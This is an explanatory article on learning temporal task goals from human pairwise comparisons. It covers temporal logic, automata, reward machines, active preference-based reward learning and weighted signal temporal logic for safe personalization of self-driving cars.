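# Learning Temporal Goals from Human Comparisons for Planning and Control

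## Tasks defined by the order of events

Learning temporal goals from human comparisons is a line of research in robotics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. A temporal goal is a task that depends on the order in which events happen, not only on the final outcome. For example, a hospital robot may have to fetch a sample before it decontaminates itself, and an office robot should bring coffee only after someone has asked for it. Researchers show a person pairs of robot runs, ask which run in each pair is better, and use the answers to infer a rule that a planner can use, so they don't have to program the goal by hand. The rule is usually a logical formula or a finite automaton, a small machine whose states record how far the task has progressed.

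Most of the tools predate the work on learning from human comparisons. They come from formal verification, the part of computer science that checks whether programs and machines behave as specified. The small task "reach A, then B, and never touch C" is enough to introduce them.

### A run, its labels and its word

For example, a robot can move left or right in a corridor of four cells. Cell 1 is C, a hazard. Cell 2 is A, cell 3 is empty and cell 4 is B. The robot starts in cell 3. One possible run is cell 3, left, cell 2, right, cell 3, right, cell 4. This sequence of states and actions is a trajectory.

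The goal refers to the events A, B and C rather than to cells, so a labelling function assigns each step of the trajectory a label, which is the set of events true at that step. A label can contain several events, since a robot can be at the charger and carry a parcel at the same time. In the corridor at most one event is true at a time, so each label can be written as a single letter, or as a dash if no event is true. The trajectory above then produces the word – A – B. Many trajectories can produce the same word. A warehouse may have thousands of routes from A to B, but learning the goal only requires sorting words into good and bad.

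The translation depends on accurate sensors. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, object that earlier methods for learning such task machines assume a perfect labelling function, whereas real sensors miss events and report events that never happened. If the corridor robot's sensor misses A, the word becomes – – – B, and a completed task looks like a failure. Their method replaces each yes-or-no event with a probability.

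### The task as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) began as a language for specifying concurrent programs, and its formulas describe runs that never end, whereas robot errands do end. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, analysed LTLf, a version for finite runs that keeps LTL's syntax but changes what some formulas mean. For example, the LTL formula for a condition that holds infinitely often means, in LTLf, that the condition holds at the last step.

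LTLf has the usual "and" (∧) and "not" (¬) and adds two operators for time. X φ holds at a step if there is a next step and φ holds there. φ₁ U φ₂, read "φ₁ until φ₂", holds at step i if φ₂ holds at some step j ≥ i and φ₁ holds at every step from i up to but not including j. Two abbreviations are common in practice. F φ ("eventually φ") is short for "true U φ", and G φ ("always φ") is short for ¬F¬φ.

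The corridor task becomes

F(A ∧ F B) ∧ G ¬C

or in English: at some step A holds, from that step on B holds sooner or later, and at no step does C hold. The word – A – B satisfies it. A holds at the second step, B holds at the fourth, and C is nowhere. The word – B – A does not. A holds only at the last step, and no B comes at or after it.

The formula above also accepts the word – B – A – B, in which the robot visits B too early and then visits A and B in the right order. Someone who says "reach A, then B" may well have meant that B is forbidden until A is reached, and this reading needs a further clause, (¬B) U A. The English sentence is ambiguous between the two goals. The difference is harmless in the corridor, but it matters if A is "put on clean gloves" and B is "handle the sample", because the instruction is meant to prevent the sample from being handled before the gloves are on.

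### The task as an automaton

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton (DFA), one that accepts exactly the words that satisfy the formula. A DFA has a finite set of states Q, an alphabet of labels Σ, a start state q₀, a set F of accepting states (not to be confused with the operator F), and a transition function δ that gives the next state for each pair of state and label. For the corridor task, on the lenient reading, four states suffice:

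| State | What it records | on – | on A | on B | on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ (start) | A still to come | q₀ | q₁ | q₀ | q₃ |
| q₁ | A done, B still to come | q₁ | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ |
| q₂ (accepting) | A, then B, and no C | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ | q₃ |
| q₃ | C touched | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ |

On the word – A – B, the automaton starts in q₀ and stays there on the first dash. It moves to q₁ on A, stays there on the next dash, and moves to q₂ on B. The word counts as a success because it ends in q₂, which is an accepting state. On – B – A, the automaton stays in q₀ through the first three labels, because a B before any A changes nothing. It then moves to q₁ on the final A, and the word fails because q₁ is not accepting. The two words contain the same four labels, so only their order makes one a success and the other a failure. The second word could still become a success, since one more visit to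 B would move the automaton from q₁ to q₂. If the robot touches C, however, the automaton moves to q₃, and no later event can move it out.

*When Automata Meet Streams* (2026), a paper on robot planning, describes the DFA as a monitor that follows a run label by label, and most systems for learning goals use it this way. Automata are also more expressive than LTLf formulas. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example "the run has an even number of steps", which a two-state DFA can check but no LTLf formula can express. A method that searches over automata therefore covers a wider class of goals than one that searches over formulas.

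Translating a formula into a DFA can produce a very large automaton. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) uses a more expressive logic than LTLf and notes that the number of states can, at worst, grow doubly exponentially, although most automata stay manageable. *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* (Wells, Kavraki and colleagues, 2020) measured the growth for tasks in which a robot must visit n places in any order and avoid certain others throughout. Three places gave an automaton of 10 states, eight gave 258, and ten gave 1,026. The count roughly doubles with each new place because the automaton must track which places the robot has already visited. At 18 places, the translation tool ran out of memory. A fixed order requires far fewer states. The corridor automaton has one state for each stage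 of progress and one for failure, so a chain of n places needs only n + 2.

### Planning with the automaton's state

A planner also needs a model of the world, and the standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general, a policy maps the whole history so far to an action, but a stationary policy depends only on the current state.

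Suppose the corridor robot moves reliably except in cell 2, where the floor slopes. A move to the right from there succeeds nine times in ten, and otherwise the robot slides into cell 1, the hazard C. In cell 3, the robot should go left if it has not yet been to A and right if it has. A policy that always takes the same action in cell 3 never completes the task. If the robot always goes left there, it moves back and forth between cells 3 and 2 until it slides into C, and if it always goes right, it never gets to A.

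This is one case of a general problem. Brafman and colleagues point out that almost all methods for solving MDPs, except online simulation methods, assume that transitions and rewards depend only on the last state and action. A reward for "coffee, but only after a request" breaks that assumption. The remedy, which they trace to 1996 work by Bacchus and others, is to add just enough information about the past to the state. For a temporal goal, the DFA provides this information.

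The construction is called the product of the MDP and the DFA. Its states are pairs (s, q) of a world state and an automaton state. The agent chooses an action a in s, the world moves to s′ with the usual probability, and the automaton reads the label of the place where the agent has arrived:

P′((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The automaton reads the label of the starting state before the first action. After that, each step in the world advances the automaton by exactly one step, so producing a word that the DFA accepts becomes reaching a pair of world state and automaton state in which the automaton state is accepting. Maximizing the probability of reaching a target state is a standard MDP problem.

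In the corridor there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, of which the robot can reach only six before the run succeeds or fails. Cell 3 now occurs twice, as (3, q₀) and as (3, q₁), so a policy can assign a different action to each. The values can be computed backwards from the end of the run. The pair (4, q₂) is success and has value 1, while (1, q₃) is failure and has value 0. From (3, q₁), a step to the right always succeeds, so the value is 1. From (2, q₁), a step to the right leads to (3, q₁) with probability 0.9 and to the hazard with probability 0.1, so the value is 0.9. From the start, (3, q₀), a step to the left leads to (2, q₁), so the value is again 0.9. No policy does better, because every successful run has to leave A across the slope. The policy is stationary on the pairs. It is history-dependent on the original world, as Wells and colleagues note of the construction in general.

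Their paper counts a run as successful as soon as any initial part of it satisfies the formula, on the idea that the system can declare itself finished at that point. If the task includes "never touch C", a robot that completes A and B and then rolls into C has still succeeded by this standard, although the automaton would reject the word of the whole run. A person who watched the whole run might judge it a failure.

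The product can be large. With eight places, Wells and colleagues obtained 24,421 reachable pairs on a 10-by-10 grid and about 2.6 million on a 100-by-100 grid.

### Reward machines

A DFA accepts or rejects a word only when the word ends. A reinforcement learner, which does not know the transition probabilities and has to discover good actions from experience, needs a numerical reward at every step. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) proposed reward machines, which read labels and change state like a DFA but also output a reward on each transition. The corridor task can use the table above unchanged, with a reward of 1 for the transition from q₁ to q₂ and 0 for all the others. To encourage partial progress, a designer could add a reward of 0.2 for the transition from q₀ to q₁,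 which a DFA cannot express.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) also defines a general version, which outputs a reward function in each state, and calls the version that outputs numbers "simple". As before, the product turns a reward that depends on history when the learner looks only at cells into an ordinary reward over pairs of cell and machine state. The machine also improves sample efficiency, meaning that the learner needs fewer environment steps. When the robot moves from cell 3 to cell 4, the learner can use the machine to work out what the move would have earned in every machine state (0 in q₀, 1 in q₁) and update its estimates for all of them from that one step.

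A reward machine can express any reward that distinguishes histories by finitely many regular patterns. Because its memory is finite, it cannot keep an open-ended count of how often the robot has visited a place.

### Why researchers ask people, and what they ask

The goal has to be learned only when nobody can write down the formula or the machine, which is often the case. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) notes that writing a formal specification tends to require close knowledge of both the environment and formal logic, which is a high bar for non-experts. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) similarly reports that encoding a reward machine is not straightforward, even for someone who knows the reward function.

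The older alternative is to infer the specification from demonstrations, but a few good runs are consistent with too many goals. Ten demonstrations that visit A and then B fit "A, then B", but also "reach B" and "do anything at all", and they don't show whether the demonstrator avoided C on purpose or had no reason to go there. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, call inferring LTL formulas from demonstrations inherently ill-posed. Researchers narrow the possibilities with templates or restricted classes of formulas, but may still need many runs labelled right or wrong. The 2025 paper's method recovers a reward machine from optimal behaviour alone, but it cannot distinguish between machines that would produce the same behaviour in that environment. It also requires the agent's choices after every possible label sequence up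 to a certain length, which few people could supply by hand. A person who cannot drive the robot or do the task cannot give a demonstration.

Questions let the learner choose what it finds out. Suppose it has narrowed the corridor task to the lenient reading, on which an early call at B does no harm, and the strict reading, on which it spoils the run. In a membership query, the learner presents one word and asks whether it satisfies the goal. The answer to "Is – B – A – B a success?" decides between the two readings. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete automaton and asks whether it is right. If it presents the lenient automaton to someone who meant the strict one, that person should answer "no" and give a counterexample such as – B – A – B. Both kinds of query are the basis of the classical theory of learning automata, which goes back to Angluin's 1987 work. Equivalence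 queries demand a lot of a person, and Shah and colleagues note that in practice testing and sampling often have to replace them.

A comparison presents two words, or two trajectories, and asks which is better. If a person prefers – A – B to – B – A – B, the learner learns nothing about which reading is correct, since people prefer a clean success to a clumsy one as well as a success to a failure. The reply "equally good", or a preference for – B – A – B, would rule out the strict reading, provided that the person never rates a failure as equal to or better than a success. Shah and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies with human subjects, say that people answer comparisons more accurately than membership queries, but that each answer carries less information.

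A person's answers to comparisons form a ranking, which is best represented by a preorder, a relation ≼ that is reflexive (x ≼ x) and transitive (if x ≼ y and y ≼ z, then x ≼ z). Here x ≼ y means "y is at least as good as x". If x ≼ y and y ≼ x both hold, x and y are equally good. If only x ≼ y holds, the person strictly prefers y, and if neither holds, the two are incomparable. If someone strictly prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, no preorder fits all their answers, so a learner has to discard or discount some of them.

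A preorder is total if every pair is comparable and partial if some pairs are not. Paths through a maze ranked by length form a total preorder, with ties between paths of equal length. But a person may decline to rank two unfinished corridor runs, one that stopped after reaching A and one that stopped after reaching B, and this is different from calling them equal. If the two runs are equally good, any run that is better than one must be better than the other, whereas if they are incomparable, a run can be better than the first and still be incomparable with the second. Numeric scores cannot represent incomparability, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Giving every trajectory a numeric score therefore imposes a total preorder before any comparisons are collected.

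## Learning a numeric reward from comparisons

Most researchers who study learning from comparisons accept this restriction. The learner assumes that a person's answers come from a reward function R, which gives each trajectory a number, and estimates R from the answers. A planner or a reinforcement learner then searches for trajectories with a high reward. Robotics researchers call this method active preference-based reward learning, where "active" means that the learner chooses which trajectories to show. The automaton approaches start from this method and replace the numeric reward with a task structure.

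### A model of how people answer

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied the idea to continuous robot motion such as driving. They chose comparisons because people find it difficult to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or assign it a numerical reward. Their reward is a weighted sum, R(x) = w · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is a list of features of the trajectory x that a designer has picked in advance, and w is the list of weights the learner must find. Zhao's (2024) lecture slides, *Alignment and Active Learning in HRI*, give a small example in which a robot crosses a grid that contains a snack and a puddle. The features are the number of snacks, the distance from the puddle, the distance from the finish and the number of steps. A person with the weights 5, 2, −1 and −1 wants the snack, likes to keep away from the puddle, and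 dislikes being far from the finish or taking more steps.

People make mistakes, so the learner needs a model of noisy answers. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(y) − R(x)))

If the two rewards are equal, the model predicts that the person picks x half the time. If x's reward is higher by 1, the prediction rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to 95%. The model therefore predicts that mistakes are most likely when the rewards are close.

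Each answer then updates the learner's belief about w by Bayes' rule. Suppose a hospital robot shows a nurse two runs to the same ward. Run x arrives two minutes earlier than run y but has one near miss with a person in the corridor. The learner starts with three candidate rewards, each with probability 1/3. Each adds 1 per minute saved and subtracts a penalty per near miss, which is 0, 2 or 4 depending on the candidate. The nurse prefers y, and later makes the same choice for another pair of runs with the same differences.

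| Penalty per near miss | R(x) − R(y) | P(nurse prefers y) | Belief after one answer | Belief after two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

The learner multiplies each candidate's old probability by the probability of the answer under that candidate, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. The candidate without a penalty still has a probability of 1% after two answers, because the nurse might have made a mistake both times. In real systems the weights are continuous, so the learner works with a random sample of candidates. Bıyık and Sadigh used 1,000 candidates in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018).

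### Choosing the next comparison

A single comparison yields at most one bit of information, so the learner's choice of which pair to show matters. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), and the published methods look only one question ahead.

Sadigh and colleagues chose the question that removes the most volume from the space of possible weights. If people never erred, each answer would place w on one side of a plane through that space, and the learner could discard everything on the other side. With noisy answers the learner lowers the probability of the disfavoured weights instead. Bıyık and Sadigh state the rule as choosing the pair x, y that maximizes

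min { E[1 − P(x preferred | w)], E[1 − P(y preferred | w)] }

where E is the average over the current belief about w. Each term is the volume that one of the two possible answers would remove, and taking the minimum protects the learner against the less helpful answer. The score is highest, at 0.5, when the learner considers both answers equally likely.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) identified a flaw in this rule. It doesn't distinguish between a learner that is unsure of the answer because it doesn't know what the person wants and one that is unsure because the person has no basis for choosing. If a robot knows only that the preferred speed lies between 0 and 10 metres per second, volume removal leads it to ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better, and few people could tell the two apart. In the extreme case, the robot shows the same trajectory twice, and the paper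 proves that this useless question always attains the maximum score. The paper argues that volume removal works in practice only because the optimization tends to stop at other, locally best questions.

Their alternative is to maximize the information gain, the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty about w. It equals

H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that the person would have when answering, averaged over the candidate weights. A good question is therefore one whose answer the learner cannot predict but the person can give with confidence. For the hospital robot, before any answers, three possible questions score as follows:

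| Question | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The same run twice | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 minutes saved against 1 near miss | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 10 minutes saved against 5 near misses | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Volume removal does not distinguish between the three questions. Information gain is highest for the last, because a nurse who ignores near misses and a nurse who minds them a lot would give opposite answers, both without hesitation.

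If the learner chooses one question at a time, the older rule is guaranteed to remove at least a share 1 − ε of the volume that the best adaptive strategy would remove, provided it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions, or about three times as many for 95%. But Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* that "volume" here refers to a distribution before rescaling, so the guarantee is little indication of how well the learner has understood the person. They add that information gain has no comparable guarantee, but it does give a natural stopping rule. Each question carries a penalty, for the person's time for example, and the learner stops when no remaining question would provide enough information to outweigh its penalty.

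Both rules are designed to learn the whole reward function, much of which is unnecessary if the user only wants one good trajectory. *APReL*, a software library for these methods by Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, also includes two rules designed to find the best trajectory, one based on regret and one on Thompson sampling. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh report that these two rules need less data to find it.

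### What people were asked in the published studies

Bıyık and Sadigh had 10 people answer 150 comparisons in a driving simulator and a ball-tossing simulator, with four features in each. They judged 70 answers enough for safe and sensible driving and 100 enough for reasonable convergence in tossing. Most of the drivers had similar preferences, but one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them for the sake of speed.

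Computing a question took longer than answering it. In simulations, choosing questions one at a time took 79 to 189 seconds per question, depending on the task. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore chose questions in batches of ten, which cut the time to about 4 to 6 seconds per question. This introduced some redundancy, because the learner cannot use the first answer in a batch to improve the second question.

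In a 2021 article, Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal. In simulations, information gain learned faster on all four tasks. However, the simulated users answered according to the probability model that the learner itself assumed, so the tests with people are stronger evidence. Fifteen participants worked with the driving and tossing simulators and 12 with a physical robot arm. Each answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. They found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. In the two simulators, they also preferred the final behaviour learned from those questions.

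In the same article, a learner given one demonstration and 10 comparisons reached an accuracy that, without a demonstration, took 30 comparisons in driving, 35 in landing a simulated spacecraft and 20 in reaching with an arm. These figures again come from simulated users. In a separate study with the physical arm, 15 participants rated a robot trained on one demonstration and 15 comparisons better than one trained on five demonstrations alone. They did not rate the system as easier to use, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

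All of these systems rely on a few hand-chosen features. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead trained a neural network as the reward and tested it on Atari games and simulated robot locomotion. People without special expertise compared short video clips of the agent's behaviour while the agent kept learning from the latest version of the reward. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough for most of the tasks. The paper estimates that 5,000 answers take about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, which works out to 3.6 seconds per answer. The method needed few human answers but many interactions with the environment, of which people judged only about 0.1%.

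### The method in 2026

Researchers have since tried to combine the flexible reward of Christiano and colleagues with the careful choice of questions of the earlier robotics work. As an intermediate step, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Maintaining a belief over all the parameters of a neural network takes a lot of computation, so *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) first trains the network on a small set of answers and records how its parameters move during training. It then maintains a belief only over the few main directions of that movement. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking uncertain quantities, updates the belief after each answer.

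*UBP2* (2026) still describes learning from few human answers as a challenge, and notes that earlier remedies often rely on additional resources, such as rewards pretrained on similar tasks, recorded transitions or human demonstrations. Its method learns the reward and a model of the environment together, from scratch.

Much of the recent work on choosing comparisons concerns language models, where the two options are written responses rather than robot runs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) criticizes existing selection rules because their guarantees cover the worst case and ignore how hard a particular problem is. It derives a bound on the number of answers that accounts for this difficulty. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares several selection rules in one system and reports that two new rules give strong results with fewer annotations.

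Credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps made a run good, matters more for long robot tasks. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) notes that one bit of feedback about a whole trajectory gives no direct information about which steps those were. Short clips narrow the search, but a clip of a few seconds cannot show that two events minutes apart happened in the wrong order.

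### Why a reward on the current state cannot express order

Better questions don't help if no reward that the learner considers can fit the person's answers. This happens with quite ordinary preferences about order.

Suppose the hospital robot can knock on a patient's door (A) and deliver medicine (B). The nurse prefers "A then B" to "B then A", because a knock after the delivery is pointless. If the robot does only one of the two, she prefers B, because the patient needs the medicine.

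Now suppose that the reward depends only on the current state, with r(A) for knocking, r(B) for delivering and 0 for a step on which neither happens. Reinforcement learners usually discount later rewards by a factor g between 0 and 1 per step. The two orders then earn

R(A then B) = r(A) + g · r(B)

R(B then A) = r(B) + g · r(A)

and the difference is (1 − g)(r(A) − r(B)). Since 1 − g is positive, "A then B" wins only if r(A) is greater than r(B). But then A alone, which earns r(A), must also beat B alone, which earns r(B). No choice of the two numbers can satisfy the nurse. With g = 0.9, r(A) = 1 and r(B) = 5, for example, the reward ranks the single events correctly but gives 5.5 to the right order and 5.9 to the wrong one.

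If there is a gap between the events, with one at step i and the other at a later step j, the factor becomes gⁱ − gʲ, which is still positive. Without discounting, g is 1, so the two orders always tie. This happens in the 2021 article by Bıyık and colleagues, where the basic reward adds up the features of all the states in a run and so ignores their order.

More answers don't solve the problem either, because the Bradley-Terry model treats the conflict as noise. Suppose the nurse always answers as described and the learner asks both questions equally often. With g = 0.9, the best-fitting reward sets r(B) about 2.8 above r(A). It gives her preference for B alone a probability of 94%, but her preference for "A then B" only 43%. These figures don't change with the number of answers. A robot that maximizes the fitted reward therefore delivers first and knocks afterwards.

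The weighted-sum approach can work around this. Bıyık and colleagues note in their description of the library that, because people compare whole trajectories, a designer can define features on the whole trajectory and treat states at different time steps differently. One feature could be 1 if the robot knocked before it delivered and 0 otherwise, and a positive weight on it would capture the nurse's preference. But the designer must know in advance that the order of these two events might matter. The driving, tossing, landing and reaching experiments used features such as speed, maximum altitude and final distance from a target, none of which indicates which of two events came first. Adding a feature for every possibility quickly becomes impractical, since ten events give 45 pairs whose order might matter and 720 rules of the form "no C between A and B".

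### Rewards with memory

The counterexample applies to rewards that depend only on the current state. A neural network can compute a reward that also depends on the past. A recurrent network does this by computing the reward from the current state and a hidden state h, a list of numbers that it updates at every step from the previous hidden state and the current input. A transformer does it by taking the earlier steps of the run as input. The learner can train either network on comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry formula.

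In the nurse's case, one bit of memory is enough. Suppose a knock earns 0, and a delivery earns 5 if the robot has already knocked and 3 if it has not. With g = 0.9, "A then B" earns 4.5, "B then A" earns 3, B alone earns 3 and A alone earns 0, which agrees with both of her preferences. A network with memory could learn such a reward from her answers, without a designer having to suspect that knocking matters. It could even work from raw sensor data, so nobody would have to define the labels A and B. This is an advantage over methods that learn automata, which usually need an accurate labelling function.

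The network does not, however, produce a description of the task. The two-part rule for deliveries is easy to read because its memory has two named values. A trained network may spread the same information over hundreds of numbers, none of which stands for "has knocked". In the corridor automaton, one row of the table shows that a run can never succeed after touching C. An engineer would normally have to test a network for this property on sample runs, and a thousand successful tests would not rule out a later failure, particularly on a run longer than any in the training data.

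Planning also becomes harder. The corridor's product had only 16 pairs, which allowed an exact solution. A hidden state made of real numbers can take a different value after almost every history, so there is no short list of pairs to plan over. A reinforcement learner can still use the hidden state as an extra input and improve by trial and error, but without the guarantee of an exact solution. It also cannot reuse each step for every memory state, as it can with a reward machine.

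Whether a network can be reused in a new setting depends on its inputs. An automaton for "knock, then deliver" works in any hospital where the robot can detect both events. A network trained on coordinates and camera images from one ward may need retraining for another. Training it on event labels instead would make it easier to transfer, but someone would have to define those labels, and avoiding that work is the network's main advantage over an automaton.

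## Learning the weights of known safety rules

A trained network does not guarantee that an unsafe run will score below a safe one. One way to guarantee this is to compute the numeric score from a rule that an expert has written. The comparisons then determine only how much each part of the rule matters to a particular person. Ruya Karagulle and Necmiye Ozay of the University of Michigan have developed this approach with several co-authors, mainly for self-driving cars. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) give the example of the rolling stop. Some drivers would rather roll slowly past a stop sign than halt, even though that is illegal, and a car that learned only from their comparisons might do the same.

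### Scoring a run against a rule

The experts write their rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTLf for sequences of numbers, such as a car's speed or its distance from a pedestrian at each time step. STL formulas refer to conditions of the form f ≥ 0 instead of events. For example, "the distance d is at least 2 metres" becomes d − 2 ≥ 0. The operators F, G and U keep their meanings but can have a time window, so F[0,10] means "at some step from 0 to 10".

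STL also measures how well a run satisfies a rule. This measure is called robustness, and a few substitutions give its value:

- A condition f ≥ 0 has the robustness f.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of its parts' values, and "or" takes the larger.
- G ("always") takes the smallest value over time, and F ("eventually") takes the largest.

To compute the robustness of φ₁ U φ₂, we consider each moment at which φ₂ might hold and take the smaller of φ₂'s value then and φ₁'s lowest value up to then. The robustness is the largest of these values.

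Suppose a car's distance from a pedestrian is 9, 6, 5 and 8 metres at four successive steps. For the rule G(d ≥ 2), the values of d − 2 are 7, 4, 3 and 6, and the robustness is the smallest of these, 3. The car obeyed the rule with 3 metres to spare at the closest point. For the rule F(d ≥ 10), the values of d − 10 are −1, −4, −5 and −2, and the robustness is the largest of these, −1. The car missed that target by 1 metre. A run with positive robustness satisfies the rule, and a run with negative robustness violates it. If the robustness is exactly zero, the run may do either.

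### Why weights cannot make an unsafe run win

Two people who accept the same rules may still prefer different drives. Weighted signal temporal logic, which Karagulle and colleagues take from 2021 work by Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, represents such differences with positive numbers. Each part of an "and" or "or" has a weight, and so does each time step of an F or G. The calculation multiplies each value by its weight before taking the minimum or maximum. For two rules joined by "and", the weighted robustness is

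min(w₁ · r₁, w₂ · r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the robustness values of the two rules.

For example, suppose a car must always stay at least 2 metres from a pedestrian and never exceed 10 metres per second. The table gives three possible drives. Every time step has a weight of 1, so only the closest distance and the top speed count.

| Drive | Closest distance | Top speed | Distance margin | Speed margin | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 3 |
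|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 m | 9 m/s | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Y | 4 m | 7 m/s | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 1 m | 5 m/s | −1 | 5 | −1 | −1 |

With equal weights, Y ranks above X. If the weight of the speed rule rises to 3, X ranks above Y, which suits a passenger who cares more about keeping far from pedestrians than about speed. The weights set how many metres count as much as one metre per second, whereas the unweighted minimum treats the two units as equal. A larger weight makes the speed margin count as larger, so the speed rule determines the score less often.

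Drive Z stays last with either pair of weights. Lowering the weight of the distance rule to 0.01 would raise Z's score to −0.01, but the scores of X and Y would still be positive. Multiplying a value by a positive number never changes its sign. The minimum of several values is positive only if all of them are, and the maximum is positive if at least one of them is, so the sign of either depends only on the signs of the values. Applying this from the innermost conditions outwards shows that the weighted and unweighted scores of any formula have the same sign. Weights can therefore change the order among the safe drives and among the unsafe ones, but can never move an unsafe drive above a safe one.

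If a person says they prefer Z to X, no weights can fit that answer, so the learner fits as many of the other answers as it can.

Weights cannot rank drives that obey a rule requiring an exact value. A stop-sign rule, for example, requires a speed of exactly zero. A stopped car meets this condition with no margin, so every lawful drive has a robustness of at most zero, and zero times any weight is still zero. Karagulle and colleagues replace the condition with a yes-or-no signal whose value is plus infinity if the car has stopped and minus infinity if it has not. When the car stops, the infinite value does not affect the minimum, so the other parts of the rule determine the ranking.

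### Fitting weights to a fixed set of answers

In the 2023 paper, the learner receives all the comparisons at once. It looks for weights that give the preferred drive the higher score in every pair, or in as many pairs as possible if the comparisons conflict. Doubling all the weights of the outermost operator doubles every score without changing any ranking, so the search can be limited to weights between 0 and 1. The search is still difficult because the minimum and maximum make the number of correctly ordered pairs jump as the weights change. The paper tries two methods. The first replaces the jumps with smooth approximations and follows the gradient, and the second draws 1,000 random sets of weights and keeps the best.

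In a pilot study, eight participants compared 50 pairs of simulated drives in each of two scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. All the drives obeyed the traffic rules. Karagulle and colleagues trained the learner on 35 of a participant's answers and tested its predictions on the other 15, repeating this with ten random splits. They compared the results with those of a Bradley-Terry model and a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Both used general features of the signals, such as how much they fluctuate at different frequencies.

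| Method | Held-out answers predicted, stop sign | Held-out answers predicted, pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula, random search | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Weighted formula, gradient search | 72.4% | too slow to finish |
| Bradley-Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

The weighted formula was at most three percentage points ahead of the better alternative in either scenario, a small margin with eight participants. The difference was much larger when the learners had to choose between a lawful and an unlawful drive. Trained on one participant's stop-sign data, which contained only lawful drives, the Bradley-Terry model chose the lawful drive in 40% of 100 such pairs and the support vector machine in 31%, both worse than guessing. After training on 50 additional pairs of lawful and unlawful drives, they reached 87% and 100%. The weighted formula scored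 100% both times, which follows from the sign argument. Generic learners can therefore learn a rule from examples, but they need examples of people or simulated cars breaking it.

Karagulle and colleagues also found that 50 comparisons could overwhelm participants. In the stop-sign scenario, they asked the same questions twice, and all the methods predicted less well for people who gave less consistent answers.

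### Choosing the questions in a driving simulator

Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues reduced the number of questions in the next version, *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They replaced the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with the weighted robustness. The learner starts with a sample of candidate weights, all equally likely. As in reward learning, it chooses questions by information gain and uses the answers to update the candidates' probabilities. It stops when one candidate reaches 99% probability or when it runs out of questions, and returns the most likely candidate.

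The most likely candidate need not be the one that fits the most answers, because the model also takes account of how confident each candidate is. The paper gives a bound on the difference. Suppose that every candidate gives each possible answer a probability of either at most u or at least 1 − u, where u is below one half. A candidate that fits all L answers with the lowest permitted confidence gives them a joint probability of (1 − u)ᴸ. A rival that contradicts N of the answers can reach at most uᴺ. The rival can win only if uᴺ is at least (1 − u)ᴸ, which means

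N ≤ L · log(1 − u) / log(u)

In the study with people, u was 0.36 and L was at most 12, so the learned weights could contradict up to five of the 12 answers, which is a weak guarantee. The proof also assumes that some candidate fits every answer, which may be false if a person answers inconsistently.

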